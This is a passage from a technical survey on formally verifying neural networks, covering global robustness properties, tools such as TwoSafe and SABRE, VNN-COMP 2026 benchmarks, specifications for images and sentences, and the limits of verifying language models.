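The rule measures closeness in the network's input numbers, which may not match closeness in the world. In ACAS Xu, for example, the directions −π and π both mean straight behind, but the rule does not compare them when ε is small. An engineer would have to add that comparison as a separate requirement.

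### Why classifiers fail the simple version

For a classifier, the obvious version of the rule is that close inputs must get the same class:

for all x and x′ in D: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then class(x) = class(x′)

No useful image classifier can keep its label unchanged under every perturbation of size up to ε across all possible images. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, ε is 1/255, and the network labels one photograph "dog" and another "cat". No pixel value differs by more than 1 between the two photographs, so 255 steps of at most ε lead from one to the other. The label changes along the way, so at least one step must cross a decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal.

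A smaller ε only increases the number of steps. The same argument works in any connected domain (one that is all in one piece), so only classifiers that give every input the same class pass. Local robustness avoids this problem because decision boundaries can run through the gaps between the certified balls.

In 2021 Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed giving the classifier an extra class that means "not robust here". In Boetius and Leue's formalisation, any two inputs within ε of each other must get the same class, or at least one must get the extra class. For example, a network satisfies this rule for ε = 0.1 if it labels numbers below −0.05 as A, numbers above 0.05 as B, and the rest as the extra class. The network must therefore return the extra class in a strip at least ε wide along every boundary between ordinary classes.

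### Robustness above a confidence threshold

In 2024 Anagha Athavale and colleagues proposed a different repair, which uses the network's confidence. The softmax function converts scores s₁, s₂, … into numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of them:

confidence = e^(highest score) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

Their property requires that if an input has confidence above a threshold τ, every input within ε of it gets the same class. This exempts inputs near a decision boundary, where confidence is usually low. In the same year, Anan Kabaha and Dana Drachsler-Cohen instead searched for the lowest confidence level above which a given perturbation never changes the class.

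*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, which Athavale also co-wrote, calls the 2024 property asymmetric because only one of the two inputs has to exceed the confidence threshold τ. It adds a weaker, symmetric version that applies only when both do. Suppose τ is 80 percent, and a small change turns a "dog" at 95 percent confidence into a "cat" at 60 percent. This violates the asymmetric property, but the symmetric one permits it on the grounds that a careful system would reject the 60 percent answer or pass it to a person.

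A network with one input x and two scores, x and 0, shows how much weaker the symmetric version is. Its confidence exceeds 75 percent when x is more than ln 3, about 1.10, away from zero. The nearest input of the other class is then more than 1.10 away, so the asymmetric property holds for any ε up to 1.10. The symmetric property holds for any ε up to 2.20, because two confident inputs of different classes are more than 2.20 apart.

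Both versions allow neighbouring inputs with low confidence to get different classes, and neither requires a confident answer to be right. The symmetric version also allows an attacker to turn a confident "dog" into an uncertain "cat", so it is useful only if the system rejects uncertain answers. Even then, an attacker can still stop the system from answering.

Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on the predicted class. With two classes, a lead of 4 points gives a confidence of 98 percent. Dividing all the scores by ten reduces the lead to 0.4 and the confidence to 60 percent, but leaves every prediction unchanged. The rescaled network might satisfy the property at τ = 0.9 only because no input reaches 90 percent. A proof therefore needs to come with evidence that some inputs exceed the threshold, and ideally an estimate of how many.

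### Two copies of one network

Katz and colleagues ran two copies of the network side by side, which turns a property of input pairs into a standard verification query. But ordinary bound propagation gives very loose bounds on the difference between the two copies' outputs.

Suppose y = ReLU(x), and two inputs between −1 and 1 are at most 0.1 apart. If the verifier bounds each copy of the network separately, both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds allow a difference of 1. That difference would require one input to be 1 and the other to be 0 or less, which the 0.1 limit rules out.

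A verifier can instead track the difference itself. If d = x − x′, then d lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign:

min(0, d) ≤ ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′) ≤ max(0, d)

The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.1, a bound that is exact and ten times tighter than before. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this layer by layer, multiplying the differences by the weights. The biases cancel because both copies share them.

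Splitting the input range would also tighten the separate bounds, but it would take a lot of computation. If x lies in a piece of width w, then x′ lies in that piece or within 0.1 of it, and the separate bounds limit the difference to w + 0.1. Proving even a limit of 0.2 would require pieces no wider than 0.1 across the positive half of the range. With many inputs, the number of pieces would grow exponentially, as it did for the tent functions.

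Tracking differences also explains how a confidence threshold helps a proof. If the confidence in a class exceeds τ, its score leads every other score by more than

g = ln(τ / (1 − τ))

Suppose one input is confidently "dog" and a close one is confidently "cat". The lead of "dog" over "cat" is above g on the first and below −g on the second, so it changes by more than 2g. If the verifier can show that no class's lead over another changes by more than 2g between close inputs, it has proved the symmetric property without locating any decision boundary. The limit 2g is about 4.4 for τ = 0.9 and only 0.8 for τ = 0.6, so a higher threshold makes the proof easier but covers fewer inputs.

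### Differential zonotopes

TwoSafe, the tool introduced with the symmetric property, tracks differences with zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set of values by a centre and several variables that each range from −1 to 1. TwoSafe uses one zonotope for each copy of the network and a third for the difference between them. For the ReLU example, it would start from

- x = 0.95a + 0.05b
- x′ = 0.95a + 0.05c
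- x − x′ = 0.05b − 0.05c

The shared variable a places the pair in the domain, while b and c move the two inputs independently. The TwoSafe team proved that this encoding includes every allowed pair and no others. A simpler encoding that used only a for both copies would always give them the same input, so the proof would miss every pair of different inputs. Another, which set the second input to x plus a separate shift of up to 0.1, could put that input outside the domain.

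Splitting the domain can also miss pairs. If the verifier cut the domain at zero and checked pairs only within each half, it would never check −0.01 against 0.01, although a decision boundary might lie between them. TwoSafe instead splits the range of a, so the two halves cover x from −1 to 0.05 and from −0.05 to 1. Because the halves overlap, every close pair falls entirely within at least one of them.

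The team tested TwoSafe on four networks:

- Law, which predicts whether a law student will pass the bar exam, with 4 inputs and 7 ReLUs
- LHC, which classifies particles at the research centre CERN, with 16 inputs and 80 ReLUs
- an ACAS Xu network, with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs
- HAR, which recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensors, with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs

The table gives TwoSafe's results for a selection of settings, with a limit of two hours per query.

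| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 2.4 s | proved, 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
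| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |

The baseline was the 2024 method, which gives two copies of the network to the verifier Marabou and had been tested only on networks with at most 15 ReLUs. It proved the Law properties in about two seconds, but none of the others. On LHC and ACAS Xu it timed out or reported false counterexamples, partly because its approximation of softmax can be off by up to 0.40 with five classes. It ran out of memory on HAR.

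The symmetric property is weaker but often took longer to prove, for example 11 seconds on HAR, compared with 1.4 for the asymmetric property. A proof of the asymmetric property also establishes the symmetric one at the same threshold, so it makes sense to try the asymmetric one first.

The HAR result is the most impressive. The proof covers the entire range of all 561 inputs, far more than in any of the contest's region benchmarks, and TwoSafe needed no splitting. A large domain is evidently less of an obstacle when the verifier only has to bound a difference. But the setting was favourable, because the permitted change was at most 1/200 of each sensor's range and the network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to help with other kinds of verification. The counterexample at τ = 0.6 shows that the same network is not robust to changes of that size at lower confidence.

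The ACAS Xu result is much less global than it sounds, because it covers only the input region used for property 1, about 0.02 percent of the operating range. An ε of 0.001 corresponds to about 60 feet of distance. The proof could also be vacuous, since the network may never reach confidence above τ in that region. The team checked whether such confidence was possible by testing the centres of the zonotopes it had propagated, and found an example for every network except ACAS Xu.

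### Splitting on the difference

Tracking differences still involves approximation. For a ReLU whose input difference d lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, verifiers usually replace the upper limit max(0, d) with a straight line:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′) ≤ u·(d − l) / (u − l)

A network with two inputs p and q shows the effect:

y = ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q)

Let p and q each range from −1 to 1, and let each change by at most 0.1. The input to each ReLU then changes by at most 0.2. Adding the two straight-line upper bounds shows that y can increase by at most 0.2 plus the change in p. This gives a bound of 0.3, while the true maximum is 0.2.

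Branch and bound can close the gap. The usual method would split on whether a neuron is on or off. SABRE, the tool presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first copy or in the second. In the example, this gives four cases:

- If both differences are positive, y changes by at most their sum, which is twice the change in p, so at most 0.2.
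- If only one is positive, the other ReLU cannot increase y, and the limit is again 0.2.
- If both are negative, y cannot increase.

Knowing the sign of a difference d does not determine exactly how much the outputs differ. If d is 0.1, the outputs can differ by anything from 0 to 0.1, depending on whether the neurons are on. SABRE is therefore incomplete, meaning that it may fail to settle a query even after it has split on every difference.

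The evaluation first ran RaVeN, a 2024 tool that tracks differences but does not split, on all 817 queries. The branch-and-bound methods then ran on the queries RaVeN did not settle. The last two columns show how many additional queries each splitting method settled.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Queries | RaVeN alone | Added by on-off splits | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
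| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Total | | 817 | 115 | 93 | 204 |

SABRE and RaVeN together settled 319 queries, or 39 percent. Time limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest photographs. On the ACAS Xu queries that at least one splitting method settled, SABRE averaged 144 seconds and on-off splitting averaged 368 seconds, counting each timeout as the full seven minutes.

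To choose which difference to split, SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the limit on the output and takes the one with the largest estimated effect. When the choice was random instead, SABRE settled 116 additional queries, down from 204.

The exception is CIFAR-10, where on-off splitting settled 16 additional queries and SABRE only 5 when inputs were at most 1/256 apart. At 3/256, SABRE settled 8 additional queries and on-off splitting 4. Splitting a tiny permitted difference gains little, while the network's many unstable neurons still cause errors. The team suggests combining both kinds of split in future work.

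The image queries are called global, but both inputs must stay within a box around one photograph, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256. This makes the queries closer to local robustness than to a guarantee over all images. The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign results therefore do not show that SABRE can verify a whole image domain, even though the networks have thousands of neurons. Only the ACAS Xu queries use operating ranges.

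### Monotonicity, Lipschitz continuity and fairness

Global robustness is one of several rules that compare runs of the same network. Boetius and Leue express the others with the same kind of hand-built additions, changing only the generator in front, which produces the inputs to compare, and the final number, which must never be negative. For Lipschitz continuity, which limits how steep a function can be, that number is

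K · (largest difference between the inputs) − (largest difference between the outputs)

This replaces the fixed δ with a limit that shrinks as the inputs get closer, so the condition has to refer to the inputs as well as the outputs. If it holds for some K, the network is also (ε, Kε)-globally robust for every ε.

Monotonicity requires an output to move in only one direction as a chosen input variable increases. The generator takes two inputs and, if necessary, swaps their values for that variable so that the second value is at least as large as the first. If the output must not increase, the number to check is the first output minus the second.

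As Boetius and Leue write this definition, the other variables may differ between the two inputs, which makes it much stricter than ordinary monotonicity. Applied to house prices, with the direction reversed, it would require every larger house to cost at least as much as every smaller one, regardless of location, and any two houses with the same floor area to have the same price. To state the usual property, a user has to give both inputs the same values for all the other variables. This also reduces the query from 2n free variables to n + 1 for a network with n input variables.

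Their fairness property concerns a sensitive attribute with a fixed list of values. If there are five values, the generator produces five versions of each person, identical except for that attribute, and five copies of the network must all return the same class. A longer list requires more copies but no more free inputs. Boetius and Leue consider this criterion too simple. A network that never receives the attribute satisfies it automatically but can still be unfair, because other inputs may reveal the same information.

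The paper includes no experiments, so it shows that existing verifiers can accept these queries but not that they can solve them in a reasonable time.

### Benchmarks available only in VNN-LIB 2.0

The four extended-track benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 that existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0 each had 50 queries, with an average limit of about 100 seconds:

| Benchmark | Network files | Queries |
|---|---|---|
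| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 31 | 50 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 |
| Adaptive cruise control (non-linear) | 1 | 50 |
| Smart Turn (multimodal) | 1 | 50 |

Ladner and colleagues had not received descriptions of these benchmarks when they published the contest report, so the names and counts are the best guide to what they test. The monotonic queries presumably check whether an advisory's score moves in one direction as a quantity such as distance increases. "Isomorphic" means having the same structure, which suggests a comparison between networks with the same layers but different weights. The number of files fits this reading because ACAS Xu has only 45 original networks, so at least five of the 50 must be new or altered. Such a comparison would test whether two networks agree on the same input, which differs from testing global robustness.

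α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points on the extended track's six benchmarks, so no other tool beat it on any of them. Vibecheck scored 574, which means that it earned at least 74 percent of α,β-CROWN's points on each one. The scores do not show how many queries anyone settled.

Neither TwoSafe nor SABRE took part in the contest, so its results do not show how the two tools compare with the leading general-purpose verifiers. The TwoSafe team notes that global robustness still has no standard benchmarks, so it had to assemble its own from networks used in earlier papers.

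## Regions that must be learned or computed

An engineer can describe an aircraft encounter with five ranges of numbers, but no such list can define the set of taxiway photographs or the set of sentences that ask for medical advice. A proof that covers more than the surroundings of known examples therefore needs another way to define the region. Researchers have used programs that produce images, the network's own neurons, and language models that turn sentences into numbers. Other methods start from the output and compute the region.

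### From positions to images

A photograph has thousands of pixel values, but many of them depend on a few physical facts, such as where the camera stood. In 2019 Yichen Yang and Martin Rinard used this to verify networks that measure something about a scene. Their method needs a range of possible states and a way of calculating the image that belongs to each state. It divides the range into small tiles and treats each one separately. Suppose a network estimates how far a camera is from the centre line of a road:

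1. Take the tile of distances from 1.0 to 1.1 metres.
2. For every pixel, find the lowest and highest brightness it can have anywhere in the tile. These limits form a box of images.
3. Use a verifier to bound the network's output over that box, say between 0.9 and 1.3 metres.
4. Compare this with the true distance, which lies between 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The network's error is at most 0.3 metres.

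The largest error found on any tile is then an upper limit on the error across the whole range. Here the correct answer is known for each state, so the proof concerns correctness at every position, whereas local robustness takes the correct answer from a photograph's label.

Each box also contains images that no camera could take, because it can combine a pixel value from one end of the tile with a pixel value from the other. Smaller tiles reduce this excess but increase the number of queries. For the contest's MetaRoom benchmark, on recognising indoor objects, Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers projected a dense cloud of measured points onto the image while moving the camera, and recorded the range of each of the 5,376 pixel values. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 queries and found counterexamples to six, though these six may be images that no camera position produces. Some of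 the tiles cover camera moves of only 0.00001 metres in either direction. At that width, covering one metre of camera travel would take 50,000 queries for one scene and one direction.

### A generator inside the query

A verifier can avoid such boxes if the production of the image becomes part of the network. Let s be the physical state, z a few numbers that describe the surroundings, G a network that draws the image, and f the controller. The verifier then checks

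f(G(s, z))

and only s and z vary. Every counterexample is now an image that G really draws.

The LinearizeNN benchmark has this form, where s is the aircraft's position and heading on the taxiway and z is a pair of numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8. The aim was to replace the controller with simple linear formulas, so the queries check that the controller's output stays within a set margin of theirs. Nine tools, including the sampling-based SobolBox, settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. In the region with the counterexample, the margin is too narrow, so an analysis of the aircraft's motion based on it would miss some of the controller's behaviour.

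These proofs require the generator's images to match the states they are supposed to show and to include what a real camera would capture.

The cGAN benchmark tests the first of these. Its generator receives a distance and four noise values, and should draw the view from a car with another vehicle that far ahead, in an image at most 64 pixels wide. A second network, the discriminator, uses the image to estimate the distance. Each query checks whether the estimate stays within a set range when the requested distance and the noise vary over small ranges. The allowed range for the estimate has the same centre as the range of requested distances but is slightly wider. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 queries and found counterexamples to 12, in which the estimate falls outside the allowed range.

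A counterexample does not show which of the two networks is wrong. A proof that they agree can also hold when both are wrong, because generators of this kind are trained against their discriminators. If the discriminator consistently estimates 30 metres as 20, the generator can learn to produce a 30-metre image when given 20 metres as input, and the two will agree. A distance estimate from a network not used in the training would be better evidence.

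None of these benchmarks tests whether the generator can produce every realistic view. In LinearizeNN, two numbers have to represent clouds, low sun, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. If a real photograph matches no setting of those numbers, the proof does not apply to it, even when the aircraft's position and heading are well inside the verified range.

The distribution-shift benchmark relies much less on its generator, which only slants a known handwritten digit. The combined network has 792 inputs, but 784 are the pixels of the fixed image, so only eight can vary. Six tools settled all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Slanting moves the digit's edges, which changes some pixels by more than a small L∞ ball allows. However, each proof still covers versions of only one image.

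### Patterns of active neurons

The network's own neurons can also mark out a region. Take the tent network from earlier:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5)

Requiring the first neuron to be on and the third off, whatever the second does, selects the inputs above −0.5 and up to 0.5 without anyone having to specify those limits. These inputs form the base of the tent.

In 2022 Geng and colleagues used such activation patterns to specify classes of images. To find the pattern for a digit, they ran the network on all the training images of that digit. The pattern fixes a neuron as on if it was on for at least a share δ of these images, fixes it as off if it was on for at most 1 − δ, and otherwise leaves it free. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every possible input with this pattern as that digit. The verifier doesn't have to split the fixed neurons into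 on and off cases, which makes the proof easier.

Once someone has proved a pattern, checking a new image against it takes a single run of the network instead of a new proof.

The choice of δ involves a trade-off. The table adds up the team's counts for the ten digits, using the 10,000 MNIST test images:

| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
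|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

Lowering δ puts more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images follow it, while raising δ allows images of other digits to follow it too. If the network classifies one of those images correctly, that image is a counterexample to the claim that the network classifies every image following the pattern as, say, a 0. At δ = 0.99, coverage ranges from 71 percent for the digit 8 to 84 percent for the digit 1. The table shows how many images follow each pattern, and proving the claim for each pattern is a separate step.

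In a 2024 follow-up, Geng and colleagues looked for patterns with as few neurons as possible, since every neuron they leave out enlarges the region. Their basic method removes one neuron at a time and asks the verifier Marabou whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the neuron stays out. They illustrate the gain on the ACAS Xu encounters where "weak left" is the right advisory:

| Specification | Share of the "weak left" region covered |
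|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same, with unnecessary neurons removed | 32.43% |

Although the team learned the best pattern from points throughout the region, it covers only a third of the region, nearly eight times as much as the balls cover. The method cannot yet verify larger networks. For VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, the team could estimate which neurons mattered but could not verify the result.

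A deeper difficulty is that the specification comes from the network being tested. A network that has learned to recognise boats by the water around them will show a consistent pattern for water, and a verifier may well prove that every input with this pattern gets the label "boat". Only the images used to find the pattern link it to real boats. In one of the 2022 paper's examples, a test image that the dataset labels as a 7 follows the verified pattern for a 1. The team presents this as a sign that the data can be imperfect, which is plausible for untidy handwriting, but the proof cannot show whether the label or the pattern is correct.

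A verifier can also combine patterns with balls, checking only the images in a ball that follow the pattern for the class. On CIFAR-10, this increased the largest provable radius by up to a factor of ten. The images left out include adversarial examples, which an attacker would choose, so the larger radius protects a system only if the system rejects every input that does not follow the pattern.

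### Boxes around sentences

Unlike images, sentences are not already numerical, so they must first be converted into numbers. For safeNLP, the contest's benchmark of questions about robots and medicine, the proposers used Sentence-BERT, a language model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The robot questions matter because European Union law requires chatbots to answer them truthfully.

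For each query, the verifier must determine whether a small classifier gives the right class at every point in the box around one sentence's variants. The proposers generate these variants by changing characters, replacing words, and having another language model rephrase the whole sentence. The classifiers have 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, and the proposers had already trained them to resist attacks within the boxes.

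In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and refuting 662. The failures were easy to find, since SuperSimple, which never splits, also found all 662 counterexamples, but they are much harder to interpret.

Almost no point in such a box is the embedding of a sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, but its bounds come from a small set of variants. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and no simple procedure turns it back into text. The 662 counterexamples are therefore not 662 questions that would fool the classifier. Counting such questions would require a search for real sentences whose embeddings lie in the failing parts of the boxes.

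A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning, because it spans the lowest to the highest value of each number separately. If each sentence is represented by two numbers, variants at (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce a box that includes (0, 1) and (1, 0), where an unrelated question might lie. If a harmless question falls inside a box of medical ones, a classifier that labels it correctly will fail the verification query. Embedding sentences from the other class and checking whether any fall inside the boxes would reveal some of these faulty specifications, but it could not show that no others exist.

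Conversely, a user may phrase the question in a way that none of the generated variants covers, and its embedding may lie outside every box. The proofs therefore depend on how well the software rewords sentences and on whether the language model places sentences with similar meanings close together, neither of which the verification query includes.

One proposal is to use verified classifiers as filters that screen messages before they reach a larger system, such as a chatbot. This is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes a proof about the filter for a proof about the chatbot's answer.

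### What is possible with language models

For a language model, a natural region would be every text up to a given length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why checking this region is impractical for a verifier that can only run the model and look at its output. With a vocabulary of V tokens (words or parts of words), there are Vⁿ texts of n tokens, and in the worst case the verifier has to try them all. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

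The paper concludes that the set of texts needs a structure that a verifier can use. For example, the set could be a regular language, which a compact pattern can describe. The pattern "are you a", followed by any of 50 adjectives and any of 20 nouns, covers 1,000 questions. Someone still has to write the pattern, and people will ask the question in ways it does not include.

Verifiers that look inside the model do not have to try every text, but so far they have mostly verified small neighbourhoods around individual inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that the most likely next token of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, stays the same under small changes to an input. Precisely bounding the scores of all 50,257 tokens would take too much computation, so the method checks the 20 highest-scoring tokens directly and uses a cruder bound for the rest. If the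 top token scores 10, the 21st scores 6, and no score can change by more than 1.5, the 21st cannot overtake the top token. In one test, 25 of 50 inputs passed the direct check but failed because the cruder bound was too loose.

Length is a separate obstacle, because the cost of most methods grows with the text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, removed this limit for small state-space models and related networks, which read a text token by token and keep a memory of fixed size. In simplified form, each memory value h changes according to

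h ← a·h + u

where u comes from the current token. If a is 0.5 and u lies between −1 and 1, a value of h between −2 and 2 stays in that range for ever, because 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2. This is forward invariance again, applied to the network's memory instead of a vehicle.

They tested two-layer classifiers of film reviews. Each word in a review could vary within a box around its own embedding and those of up to eight synonyms, and any amount of other text could come before the review. When that text repeated a single neutral token, they certified 85.5 percent of 200 reviews for one type of network and 75.7 percent for another. When it could mix 8 or 64 different tokens, they certified none. A box around even eight tokens contains far more than those tokens, so the boxes caused the same problem as in safeNLP.

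The certified networks had also come to retain less of their earlier input. Xie and Alanwar could find no trace of a review in the networks' memory after another 4,096 tokens. A network that quickly loses earlier input is easy to protect against distant text but of little use for long documents.

GPU memory is a further limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard verifiers must fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on a single GPU. Researchers are working on better methods for larger models. For example, ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, proposes a new way of representing sets of values inside GPT models. But a faster verifier would not answer the question raised by safeNLP of what set of numbers corresponds to a meaning.

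### Working backwards from the output

A tool can compute which inputs lead to an acceptable output, instead of checking a region chosen in advance. These inputs form the preimage of the output condition. For the tent network and the condition y ≥ 0.25, the preimage is every x from −0.25 to 0.25.

For larger networks, an exact preimage is usually too complicated to compute, so tools approximate it. An inner approximation contains only inputs that meet the condition but may leave some out, while an outer approximation contains every input that meets the condition but may also include some that don't.

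Both follow from the linear bounds that verifiers already use. After a split at zero, the bounds for x from 0 to 1 are

0.5 − x ≤ y ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x

The lower bound is at least 0.25 when x is at most 0.25, so those inputs must meet the condition. The upper bound is below 0.25 when x is above 0.5, so those inputs must fail. The left half is a mirror image. The inner approximation therefore runs from −0.25 to 0.25, which happens to be exact, and the outer one runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

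An engineer setting operating limits for a network needs an inner approximation of the safe region, because everything inside it is safe. To show that a dangerous output can arise only in a few situations, the engineer needs an outer approximation of the inputs that cause it. If this outer approximation is empty, the result is an ordinary proof of safety.

Some contest tools already work this way. CORA repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs and shrinks the enclosure, and NNV can compute the complete set of counterexamples for some networks. Of the 139 ACAS Xu queries that the best tools proved in 2026, CORA proved 137 and NNV 130. CORA also settled every LinearizeNN query, but neither tool proved anything on the cGAN benchmark. These results measure only yes-or-no verdicts, because the contest doesn't score the size of a safe region.

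Other methods approximate the region itself. In 2023 Suhas Kotha and colleagues adapted fast bound propagation to compute outer approximations. PREMAP, by Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang and Marta Kwiatkowska, computes both inner and outer approximations as collections of flat-sided pieces, and repeatedly splits the pieces to bring the approximation closer to the true region.

The gap between the inner and outer approximations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose each of d inputs lies between −1 and 1 and passes through a tent function, and all d outputs must be at least 0.25. The inner approximation fills (1/4)ᵈ of the input box and the outer one fills (1/2)ᵈ, so the outer one is twice as large for one input and 1,024 times as large for ten.

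### Why measuring a region is harder than checking it

A verifier that only has to decide whether a whole region is safe can stop at the first counterexample. To measure how much of the region is safe, it has to trace the entire boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With five inputs, that boundary is a four-dimensional surface. If the verifier splits the region into boxes that span 1 percent of each input's range, a flat boundary across the region passes through about 100⁴, or 100 million, boxes.

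In 2023 Luca Marzari and colleagues proved that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in #P, a class of counting problems. Even when a fast method can find one solution to a problem, there may be no known fast method for counting all of them, as with logic puzzles whose clauses have only two parts.

In 2024 Marzari and colleagues therefore proposed giving up certainty. Their method collects boxes that are almost entirely safe, with a stated level of confidence based on random sampling. The basic idea needs only a short calculation. Suppose more than 0.1 percent of a box is unsafe. The probability that n random points all miss the unsafe part is then less than

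0.999ⁿ

which falls below 0.001 when n reaches 6,905. If all 6,905 points are safe, the user can be 99.9 percent confident that at least 99.9 percent of the box is safe. To keep that confidence across as many as 1,000 boxes, the number of points per box only has to double. The calculation involves neither the number of inputs nor the size of the network.

This is useful for mapping where a network behaves well, and for comparing two networks whose safe regions are too complicated to compute exactly. It cannot replace a proof in a control system, because the system may move towards states in the permitted 0.1 percent.
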